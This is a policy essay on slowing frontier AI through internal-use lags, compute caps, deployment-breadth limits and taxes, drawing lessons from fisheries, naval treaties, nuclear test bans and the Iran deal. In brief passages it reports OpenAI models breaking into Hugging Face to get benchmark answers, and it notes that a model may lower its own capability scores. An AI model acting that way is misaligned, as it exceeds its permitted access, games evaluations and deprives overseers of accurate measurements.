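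The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger also wants to block internal deployment, and prefers this to moving compute away from research. According to elifland and romeo, he mostly has in mind a system based on risk assessments, so how long a model stayed out of use would presumably depend more on its danger than its age. Such a block would keep a worrying model away from the company's code and data while letting researchers continue to use a safer one. A company with good evidence of safety might not have to wait at all, whereas a compute cap would slow it as much as a company without that evidence.

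Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that blocking dangerous deployments should not be the only way to slow AI. A company with poor security might have its newest methods stolen even if it never used, or even built, a dangerous model. Waiting for clear danger also leaves little room for error. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so pressure to continue would probably determine the outcome of close cases. A fixed lag avoids this problem, because an auditor only has to check a date, but it delays a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one.

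### How much time a lag buys

A lag costs a company more when models are improving quickly. Let the speed-up from AI be how many times more productive researchers are with AI's help than without it. If it grows steadily, a lag divides it by

2^(length of the lag ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the newest model makes researchers 10 times as productive as they would be without AI, but some researchers only have a model from nine months earlier. If the speed-up doubles every 6 months, the lag divides it by 2^(9/6), or 2.8, so those researchers are 3.5 times as productive. If it doubles every 24 months, the lag divides it by 2^(9/24), or 1.3, so they are 7.7 times as productive.

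| Lag | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | ÷ 1.05 | ÷ 1.03 | ÷ 1.01 |
| 60 days | ÷ 1.26 | ÷ 1.12 | ÷ 1.06 |
| 90 days | ÷ 1.41 | ÷ 1.19 | ÷ 1.09 |
| 9 months | ÷ 2.8 | ÷ 1.7 | ÷ 1.3 |

The AI Futures Project considers this one of the rule's main attractions. The lag has more effect when progress is faster, and therefore probably more dangerous, without a regulator having to notice the change. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research might also accept the rule, since they would expect it to be only a small burden.

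The formula only works once the speed-up is large. If Greenblatt's guess is right that AI made Anthropic's staff 1.55 times as productive, taking AI away altogether would have divided their productivity by only 1.55, so no lag could have divided it by 2.8. The lag's effect also changes over time. As the lag slows research, a nine-month-old model is less far behind the newest one, which weakens the effect. But each late model also delays its successor further.

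Estimating the total delay therefore requires a model of the whole process. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the latest version of that model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability. Both analyses considered the waiting periods that Amodei has proposed or adopted.

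| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The first two delays in the bottom row are Lifland's figures for a wait of 60 to 90 days. He generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might achieve less. The two sets of estimates agree partly because they come from the same forecasting model, so any mistakes in it would affect both.

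The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait, using a model that is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026) ignores this in a deliberately favourable calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, and that nothing happens during each 14-day wait, for a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He finds even that hopelessly inadequate, and Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half as long.

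Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay to superintelligence grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The AI Futures Project's nine-month wait might then provide the extra time Amodei describes, though a proportional relationship that holds at 60 days could easily fail at 270.

A company would struggle to adopt a nine-month lag alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With the longer lag, a company's researchers could soon be working with weaker models than its rivals were selling to the public.

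### Lags compared with compute caps

Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean have at most a slight preference for compute caps over lags and freezes. They think a cap slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze has longer-term and structural benefits. They wrote the comparison quickly and think they may change their minds. If one policy were much easier to get adopted, they would push for it.

A lag reduces labour and a cap reduces compute. Greenblatt's formula for research speed gives labour and compute similar weight, so a lag and a cap might have similar effects. The table shows research speed relative to having no rule, for a nine-month lag and for a cap that cuts the research share from 66% to 15%.

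| Speed-up from AI doubles every | Lag alone | Cap alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 56% | 51% | 29% |
| 12 months | 75% | 51% | 39% |
| 24 months | 87% | 51% | 44% |

The lag nearly matches the cap only when AI is improving very fast. At the speed-up of 1.55 that Greenblatt guessed, even a complete ban on using AI for research would leave 79% of the speed. This supports the view that a cap works sooner. But the cap's effect is constant in the table, although it should also grow as AI systems take over more of the work.

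Tadepalli's argument also favours the cap. If less than half of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI labour, a lag would slow only the smaller part of it. The case for a lag depends more on later progress, because total compute can keep growing under a fixed percentage cap, whereas a lag always keeps the newest model out of research. The AI Futures Project found that a lag allows faster progress than its compute minimums while AI is relatively weak and slower progress once AI is strong, and the project prefers that order.

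### What counts as AI research

To enforce a lag, an auditor has to decide whether a model's work is helping with AI research. Some cases are easy. Lifland quotes Amodei describing a range from writing code to filter data, which companies have had models do for years, to a model building its successor with no human involvement. Most real work lies between the two. An engineer might ask the newest model to fix a database that both the billing department and the researchers use, or to summarise published papers for a colleague who designs training runs.

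A compute cap depends on the same boundary, but small mistakes matter less. If an auditor misclassifies 1% of a company's compute, the company gains about that much extra research compute. Under a lag, a tiny amount of compute can be very valuable, because the newest model could read the results of a month's experiments in a few minutes and suggest what to try next. An auditor who looked mainly at large jobs would miss this. The auditor also needs a full account of the company's compute, which Lifland thinks nearly every rule on pace requires.

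A lag that applies only inside companies leaves another loophole, because customers can use the new model at once. A company could hire an outside firm to do research with the model and buy the results, or an employee could ask the public version for advice. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish internal lags from uniform ones, which also delay external use. A uniform lag would close most of this loophole, but it would keep each new model from the public for nine months and remove the advantage of letting the public see a model before the company uses it for research.

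The AI Futures Project would ideally let companies use new models for testing, monitoring and safety research during the delay, but would drop these exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. It suggests that companies could instead use AI for safety research only within the share of compute whose results they must publish.

Companies practically need an exemption for testing, because a delay is much less useful if nobody may examine the model during it. But testing is also risky. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark they were taking.

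## Limits on how widely models are deployed

A limit on deployment breadth controls how widely a model may be used after its release, while a lag or a minimum interval between releases controls when people may begin to use it. This limit slows the use of AI, but it slows the creation of more capable systems only if lower sales leave companies with less money for research.

### Four meanings of breadth

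Breadth of deployment can mean the number of users, the volume of inference, the range of tasks or sectors, or the actions a model may take without asking permission. Some of these can increase while others decrease.

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that answers a million customers' questions about any of its services. The bank then shuts down the chatbot and gives each of its 200 loan officers an AI agent, which processes loan applications all day and can pay out money by itself. Each customer used 5,000 tokens a month, and each agent uses 100 million.

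| | Chatbot | Loan agents |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Tokens per month | 5 billion | 20 billion |
| Tasks | Questions about any service | Loan applications only |
| Permissions | Answer questions | Approve loans and pay out money |

The agents have 99.98% fewer users than the chatbot but use four times as much inference. They do a narrower range of tasks, with much wider permissions. A regulator worried about the loan officers' jobs, or about money going to the wrong people, would prefer the chatbot, but a limit on users would favour the agents.

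Volume is the easiest of the four to measure, because companies bill for tokens. Users are harder to count, since one person may have several accounts and one business account may serve thousands of people who don't know which model they are using. Measuring the range of tasks requires classifying conversations. Permissions may be the hardest for a developer to see, because customers often set them on their own systems.

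### Counting users in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, applies its strictest rules to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission requires platforms and search engines to update their user figures at least every six months. Once the Commission designates a service as above the threshold, the service has four months to comply, and it loses the designation only after a full year below the threshold.

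The figure is a monthly average over six months. For a search engine, a user is anyone who submits a query and sees results, with or without an account. A person who asks one question in a month therefore counts as much as one who uses the service all day.

ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* (Jahangir, 2025) reports that OpenAI declared 120.4 million monthly users in October 2025, counting only ChatGPT's search feature. The Commission then had to decide whether that feature was a separate service or part of ChatGPT, which Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* identifies as the key question. By March 2026 the monthly average had reached 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). The Commission designated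 ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). By then, more than fourteen months will have passed since OpenAI declared a figure well over twice the threshold, and Anthropic alone has released three versions of Fable in that time.

Companies have also disputed which users count toward the threshold. The online retailer Zalando had more than 83 million users in the EU but argued that only about 31 million counted, because the law covers platforms for outside sellers and Zalando also sells its own stock. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in September 2025 because Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen the outside sellers' goods. The messaging service Telegram declared 41 million users in 2024, which kept it below the threshold, and Commission officials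 looked into whether the figure was too low.

An AI developer could make a version of Zalando's argument that is harder to answer. If a shop builds its assistant on the developer's model, the shop's customers use the model without visiting the developer's own service, so a count of visitors to that service leaves them out.

The EU AI Act partly addresses this by counting businesses. Annex XIII lists criteria by which the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. One criterion is reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a developer has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold. The business count can still misstate reach, because a firm that signed up and never used the model counts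 the same as one that passes it on to five million customers.

Neither law stops a service from growing. If the DSA's threshold were a ceiling, OpenAI would have to turn away 114 million of ChatGPT's 159 million European users. A slow and disputed user count is workable when the threshold only triggers extra duties, but a ceiling would need a faster and more certain one, because the company would have to refuse every disputed user.

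### Widening access in stages

Utah has tried limits that restrict growth. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot there in which an AI app issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The app scans the patient's face from five angles, asks about medical history and produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, explains that the app prescribes only topical treatments and refers severe cases to a doctor. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of the pilot.

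| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

To move up a stage, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with the doctors and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. The pilot therefore makes two kinds of wider deployment conditional, because each stage increases both the number of patients and the app's freedom to act. The range of tasks stays fixed because the state's agreement with the company (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars Nolla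 from using its exemption for anything outside the approved proposal. The agreement lasts twelve months and forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm.

Small stages catch common faults but can miss rare ones. If the app caused a serious adverse event in one patient out of 500, there would be an 82% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and a 37% chance of seeing none among the first 500. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but for riskier drugs a regulator would want larger stages or stricter targets. Utah has set both for another company, Legion, whose AI handles prescription renewals and must pass a patient to a human if it detects signs of mania or suicidality. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors check Legion's first 250 requests beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards, and the AI must agree with them on more than 98% of the first group and more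 than 99% of the second.

How fast such a scheme widens access depends on the evidence. In January 2026 Utah began an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI also renews prescriptions. About three months later the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The state knew of no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

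### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Anthropic staged access to its model Claude Mythos Preview by choosing who could use it. By April 2026 it considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model would go to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but not to the public. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

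By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two reasons why such tight restrictions couldn't last. The company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools, so the roughly 200 with access were at most about one in a thousand. It also expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. But it reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying and fixing them. Giving the model to more people who only look for flaws would add to the backlog.

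In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general access. A week later it opened a version, Claude Fable 5, to the public, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported. It could do this because it had broadly blocked security work, including much legitimate defence. On 12 June Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Access had therefore expanded within days from about 200 organisations to a large public, while the range of permitted tasks had shrunk. A user count that companies update every six months would have recorded this long after it happened.

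In August Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Customers could have it scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they couldn't give it other instructions, and a person had to approve each patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered vetted security teams three tiers of access since October. Mythos 5.2, the newest version, is also available to vetted life scientists (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

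Choosing users this way requires knowing who they are, which is feasible for 200 organisations but much harder for the public. The government's June order against foreign nationals led to a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic could not reliably check each user, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

### Taxing deployment

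A tax on deployment would slow the spread of AI without anyone having to decide who may use it. The obvious version is a flat token tax, which charges the same amount for every token a model processes.

felipecalerof has two objections. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control come mostly from more capable models, and a token tax falls on use. For unemployment the tax does at least fall on the right activity, but it hits AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them. There is a further difficulty in the arithmetic. After its trial period, Mythos Preview cost $125 per million tokens of output. A flat tax of $5 would raise that price by 4%, and would double the price of a weaker model that costs $5. In proportion to price, the tax falls hardest on the models least likely to replace anyone.

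His alternative is a capability-gated deployment tax, whose rate rises with the model's capability. For example, a government might leave the $5 model untaxed and tax the $125 one at 40%, raising its price to $175. Companies would still buy the stronger model where it was worth $175 to them, and use a weaker one elsewhere.

The argument depends on stronger models being more likely to replace workers than to assist them. felipecalerof isn't sure they are, since automation can also create new tasks, so he would choose the tax based on what happens to jobs. If job losses follow capability, he would use the gated tax. If they follow the volume of AI use, a flat tax is better, and if there are no significant job losses, neither tax is needed. This is sensible, but economists may take years to separate these patterns in employment data, and the models change every few months. He also admits that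 regulators have no good way to rank models for the tax. Computation per query is one possible measure, but it is imperfect, and a company could get around it by making a model that does more with less computation.

### Which harms depend on breadth

Limits on deployment are most strongly linked to job displacement, because even a very capable model displaces workers only if it is used. Suppose employers would replace a million workers a year with AI, and up to 600,000 displaced workers a year could find new jobs. The number without work would then rise by 400,000 a year. A limit that halved the speed of adoption would reduce displacement to 500,000 a year, few enough for all of them to find new jobs. Volume and range of tasks matter most for displacement, while the number of users matters little, as the bank's 200 loan agents illustrate.

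Limiting the number of users also reduces the risk of misuse, but halving it can reduce the risk of a disaster by much less than half. Suppose that one user in a million would try to cause a disaster with a model, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. With 200 million users there are 200 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. Halving the number of users only reduces that chance to 63%. Restricting the model to a few hundred vetted organisations reduces it to almost nothing, unless somebody steals the model or an insider abuses it. For crimes such as fraud, where the harm comes from many separate offences, halving the number of users roughly halves the harm.

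Limits on users, volume and sectors do very little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory. The OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face had no outside users to restrict. Limits on permissions can help, because a company can decide whether a model under test may reach the internet or have working passwords. But those limits would have to govern the company's own conduct, and most proposals to limit deployment concern its customers.

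### What wide use teaches

Many people in AI think narrow deployment is dangerous, because wide use reveals faults that testing misses. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses has about a 5% chance of appearing among 500 patients, but would appear about a hundred times among a million users. Utah also can't measure most of the benefits of Doctronic's pilot until it lets the pilot expand.

People also adapt to the AI they encounter. felipecalerof opposes a moratorium on data centres partly because it would hold back the spread of weaker AI, and so limit the chance to stress-test institutions while the stakes are low. A school that has dealt with this year's models is probably better prepared for next year's than one that has only read about them.

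This argument works well for faults that are visible and reversible. It is much weaker when a single use can do lasting damage, or when the harm is hard to notice, as when thousands of companies rely on the same subtly flawed advice. It also doesn't require everyone to get a model at once, since the choice of users can matter more for learning about a risk than their number. Project Glasswing produced over 10,000 discoveries from about 50 organisations, because Anthropic chose organisations with a lot of code to check and people who could fix it.

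### Models that nobody can meter

All of these limits require someone who can measure a model's use and stop it. A developer can do both if it runs the model on its own computers. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer then can't see how many people run it, what they use it for or what permissions they give it. The developer also can't collect a tax per token or recall the model if the second stage of a pilot goes badly. A regulator can therefore limit how widely an open-weight model is deployed only before its release.

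Open-weight models also weaken the limits on other models. felipecalerof points out that they cap any deployment tax, because customers will switch to them once the tax is high enough. Suppose a task costs $6 with a closed model and $3 with an open one that the customer runs itself, and the closed model's work is worth $5 more. The customer will pay a tax of up to $2 per task. Above that, it switches and the government collects nothing. If the open model is good enough to replace the worker, the job disappears anyway. The cap falls as open models improve.

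### When a research cap widens deployment

When a government caps research compute, the most profitable use for a company's freed chips is usually serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, so the company could sell about 2.7 times as much inference. It would probably cut prices to find buyers, so AI would spread faster just as the government slowed its development.

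That suits those who want defenders and the public to catch up with the frontier, but it is awkward for a government that is also worried about jobs. If the same government limited customers to 25% of the company's compute, the idle share of the company's chips would rise from 7% to 33%. The company would want to rent out the idle chips, and the regulator would have to track them to whoever rented them.

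Limiting deployment can also speed up research, as delaying a release can. If a government halved the original 19% of compute serving customers and left research alone, the company could move the freed 9.5% into capabilities work, raising that share from 66% to 75.5%. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour fixed, research would go about 6% faster. Lost revenue would counteract this over time.

felipecalerof recommends a research cap and a deployment tax together, and the design of the tax affects how badly they conflict. Under a flat token tax, the chips released by the cap would face the same charge whatever the company ran on them. Under a capability-gated tax, the company could fill them with weaker models and pay little or nothing, provided it could find enough customers who wanted those models.

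## Rate controls on other technologies

No government has yet limited AI to a chosen rate of progress, so evidence on how such limits work has to come from other fields. Limits on fishing are the closest match to a cap on training compute, because regulators have restricted how much boats fish while better equipment keeps increasing the daily catch.

### More fish from the same boats

A manager who wants to protect a stock of fish can limit effort, such as the number of boats or the days they spend fishing, or can limit the catch directly. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, relates the two with the catch equation:

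C = q × E × D

C is the catch, E is the effort, D is the density of fish in the water, and q is catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. As long as q stays constant, a limit on days at sea also limits the share of the stock that boats take.

But q rises as crews get better equipment and learn to use it. On Australian prawn trawlers, satellite navigation added 4% to fishing power. Boats that also had a plotter gained 7% in the first year and 12% by the third. During the 1950s, better radio roughly doubled the fishing power of Japanese purse seiners, which catch fish by surrounding them with a net. Fisheries scientists call the unmeasured part of this growth "effort creep".

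*Technological development in fisheries management*, a review of technological improvements in fishing, puts the average gain at 3.2% a year. According to Hoyle's summary, Palomares and Pauly found that most of 51 published estimates lay between 2% and 4%. Another group inferred a gain of 5% from the history of the world's catch in the 20th century. Part of that gain came from efficient ways of fishing displacing inefficient ones.

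| Estimate | Yearly rise in fishing power | Time for fishing power to double |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies in Palomares and Pauly's review | 2–4% | 18–35 years |
| Average in *Technological development in fisheries management* | 3.2% | 22 years |
| Rate that best fits the 20th-century catch | 5% | 14 years |

Shorter studies tend to produce higher estimates. Palomares and Pauly's formula gives 4.3% a year for a study covering ten years and only 1.3% for one covering a century. They suspect that the short studies' estimates are too high because researchers tend to publish such studies when a powerful new tool has just arrived. Hoyle thinks the long studies' estimates are too low because they leave out equipment added to old boats and knowledge that crews build up.

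The definition of fishing effort matters too. A boat can get around a limit on fishing days by putting its net out more often each day, but this wouldn't work if the limit were on the number of times the net is used. Similarly, AI developers can get around a limit on the number of chips by using faster ones, but not a limit on the number of operations. Neither fishing limit accounts for better nets, just as neither AI limit accounts for better training methods.

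Under a catch limit, a boat with better sonar just fills its quota sooner, but better equipment can still mislead the manager who sets the quota. A safe quota depends on how many fish there are, and most of the international bodies that manage tuna have no independent survey, so they infer the size of the stock from the catch per unit of effort. Suppose the stock falls by 20% over ten years while fishing power rises by 3.2% a year, or 37% in total. The catch per day then rises by about 10%, and a manager who ignores the better equipment will conclude that there are more fish and may raise the quota. Hoyle recommends that assessments always allow for some effort creep (growth in fishing power), because a rate of zero is rarely plausible.

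*Technological development in fisheries management* lists creep among the reasons many stocks are overexploited and fleets are too large, and finds that managers often ignore it. By 2012 the world's boats were catching less per unit of engine power and fishing time than in 1950, despite new equipment, because there were so many fewer fish. That comparison combines all fisheries regardless of their rules, so it can't show how much better catch limits did than effort limits.

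A fishery manager can offset a 3.2% annual creep in fishing power by cutting permitted days by about 3% a year, which a fleet might tolerate. Recent estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency in AI doubles in months, so a compute cap would need far deeper cuts. Better AI models also help build their successors, which isn't true of better sonar. Capability is also harder to measure than a catch, which an inspector can weigh on the quay, because different measures of AI capability give different growth rates.

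### Ships designed around a treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their navies by weight. The treaty is printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of Foreign Relations of the United States.

| Type of ship | Total for the US and Britain, each | Total for Japan | Largest single ship | Largest gun |
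|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 tons | 81,000 tons | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two | 8 inches |
| Other warships, such as cruisers | None | None | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

With a few exceptions, the five powers also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years. Each government told the others the weight and main dimensions of a new carrier or capital ship when it laid the keel and again when it finished the ship, but the treaty appointed no inspectors. The official weight, called standard displacement, included crew, ammunition and stores but not fuel, so a navy could extend a ship's range without using much of its allowance.

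The treaty did shrink the battle fleets. According to StMU Research Scholars, a university history site, Britain had to destroy 23 capital ships, the United States 30 and Japan 17. Competition moved to cruisers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, recounts that the negotiators argued so fiercely over a cap on the total tonnage of smaller ships that they dropped the idea. They kept only a limit of 10,000 tons per ship, based on an existing British class, and this soon became the standard size for a new cruiser.

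By December 1924 the United States was planning eight powerful new cruisers, Japan and France six each, and Italy two, all of which the treaty allowed. Ashburton Guardian's *Dodging the Treaty* (1924) describes one design that stayed within 10,000 tons and could fire 2,246 pounds of shells at once, compared with 600 for a light cruiser of the First World War. An American officer, Captain Knox, warned that the new ships would destroy the agreed ratios between the fleets and bring back expensive competitive building.

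Navies also adapted to the limit on battleships by converting capital ships into carriers. The treaty let each power convert two that it would otherwise have scrapped, which may have unintentionally encouraged such conversions, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the period. The negotiators had foreseen that a power might put a flight deck on a battleship and call it a carrier, so they restricted carriers' guns to prevent this.

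In London in 1930, the powers closed the gap on cruisers by limiting the number of heavy cruisers and the total weight of light ones that Britain, the United States and Japan could each have. But they distinguished the two types by their guns, which could be no larger than 6.1 inches on a light cruiser. Naval Gazing (2019) notes that a light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons, so a navy could build light cruisers as big as its heavy ones. Japan resented its smaller allowance, as EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* explains, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

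The stated aims of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty were to help keep the peace and reduce the burden of competition in arms. It achieved the second aim for battleships for more than a decade, but much less for anything else. Its treatment of cruisers is most relevant to AI. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and a cap on the size of each training run would similarly let a company carry out as many runs as it likes just below the limit. A cap on total research compute is more like the treaty's limit on total battleship tonnage, which left far less room for a race.

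The naval analogy fails in part because AI training is harder to observe than shipbuilding, and a model can be stolen by copying it. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch. Naval designers also faced physical limits on how much armour, speed and firepower they could fit into 10,000 tons, but nobody knows the comparable limits for a training run of a given size.

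### Measuring an explosion from another continent

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised the figure after learning overnight that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits, so van der Vink and Paine conclude that the Americans probably chose 150 because it interfered least with their weapons program.

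The limit did not take effect until April 1976. In the meantime, the United States tested new warheads and bombs at around two to seven times the coming limit, and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. Both countries therefore already had much of the data that the limit would have kept them from collecting. An AI law with a starting date announced well in advance would give companies a similar reason to hurry their largest training runs.

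Each side planned to check the other with seismometers. An explosion sends waves through the earth, and their size, or magnitude, rises with the logarithm of the yield:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. American scientists had worked out the constants A and B from explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada, where hot rock absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The cold, solid rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits more of it, so the same bomb looked larger there. The bias correction was supposed to remove this difference. A 1965 test in Alaska showed how much such a correction mattered, because the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton bomb.

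The method also had random error. Officials described it as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining independent types of wave reduces the error. If each type is accurate to a factor of two, two types together are accurate to a factor of 1.6, and three to a factor of 1.5.

In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force accepted that a bias correction was needed, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Legal tests close to the limit then looked like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" cheating. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed these accusations to a failure to allow properly for geology. The *Executive Summary* of a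 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reports that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might be estimated above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above it, and both countries' records were consistent with compliance.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* sets out the critics' argument that random error made the treaty impossible to verify. Defense officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and a country that cheated couldn't control the direction of the error. If measurements were unbiased and uncertain by a factor of two, a 200-kiloton test would have about a 21% chance of appearing legal, and three in a row would have less than a 1% chance of all appearing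 legal. Noisy measurements can therefore reveal repeated cheating even when they can't settle any single case. The negotiators had also allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

The best way to correct the bias was to compare readings with tests of known size. The original treaty required both countries to exchange such data, but only after ratification, and the Senate held back partly because it doubted the measurements. The two countries finally exchanged the data in 1988. That year Soviet scientists visited Nevada to see President Reagan's preferred method, which used a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The cable measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation, while distant Soviet seismometers measured it at 140. According to FAS, a scientists' organisation, the treaty came into force in December 1990, more than sixteen years after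 Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

van der Vink and Paine think measurement was mainly an excuse, and that two administrations wanted to go on testing. Paine worked for an environmental group that supported a full ban, but a former Pentagon official gave much the same account after he left office.

The limit seems to have held, but the *Executive Summary* concludes that test treaties hadn't stopped either country from developing new kinds of warheads and bombs. The two countries carried out a total of about 500 tests from 1976 to 1990. Large yields also became less important, because missiles grew more accurate and designers got better at using small explosions to predict large ones.

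Limits on AI capability scores would face both kinds of error. Companies could reduce the bias by each scoring the same reference model on their own tests, much as the two governments eventually exchanged known yields. But an explosion's signal crosses borders whether or not the country responsible cooperates, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought no method of muffling an explosion above 10 kilotons was credible. Trained models don't emit a comparable signal, and a company or the model itself may be able to lower the model's score.

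### A year away from a bomb

In negotiating the 2015 agreement with Iran, American negotiators started from a target for breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough nuclear material for one bomb, usually taken as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran's breakout time was two to three months before an interim deal in 2013. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that the negotiators were instructed to raise it to a year and keep it there for at least a decade, so that other countries would have time to respond.

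Nobody can limit breakout time directly, so the negotiators worked back from it to quantities that inspectors could check. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of its explosive form, uranium-235. Breakout time therefore depends on how many centrifuges a country has, how good they are, how much uranium it has already enriched and how far. For the first ten years, Iran could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest design, the IR-1. For fifteen years, it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, with a uranium-235 share of no more than 3.67%. These limits were partly interchangeable, since a larger stockpile with fewer centrifuges could have given the same breakout time.

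The enrichment limit mattered a great deal because enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching the 90% used in weapons (Arms Control Association, *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*, 2020). In 2013, Iran had almost enough uranium enriched to 20% for a bomb, so the interim deal required it to dilute or convert that material.

The estimate of a year depended on how well the centrifuges worked. Analysts measure their output in separative work units (SWU). According to the Washington Institute, the United States assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year for each IR-1, while Iran used 0.66. If breakout time is inversely proportional to output, Iran's figure would have meant 16 to 18 months under the same limits, instead of 12. But remarks by the head of Iran's atomic agency implied about 1.3 SWU, and the Washington Institute calculated that breakout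 might then take seven or eight months.

| Date | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim deal | 2–3 months |
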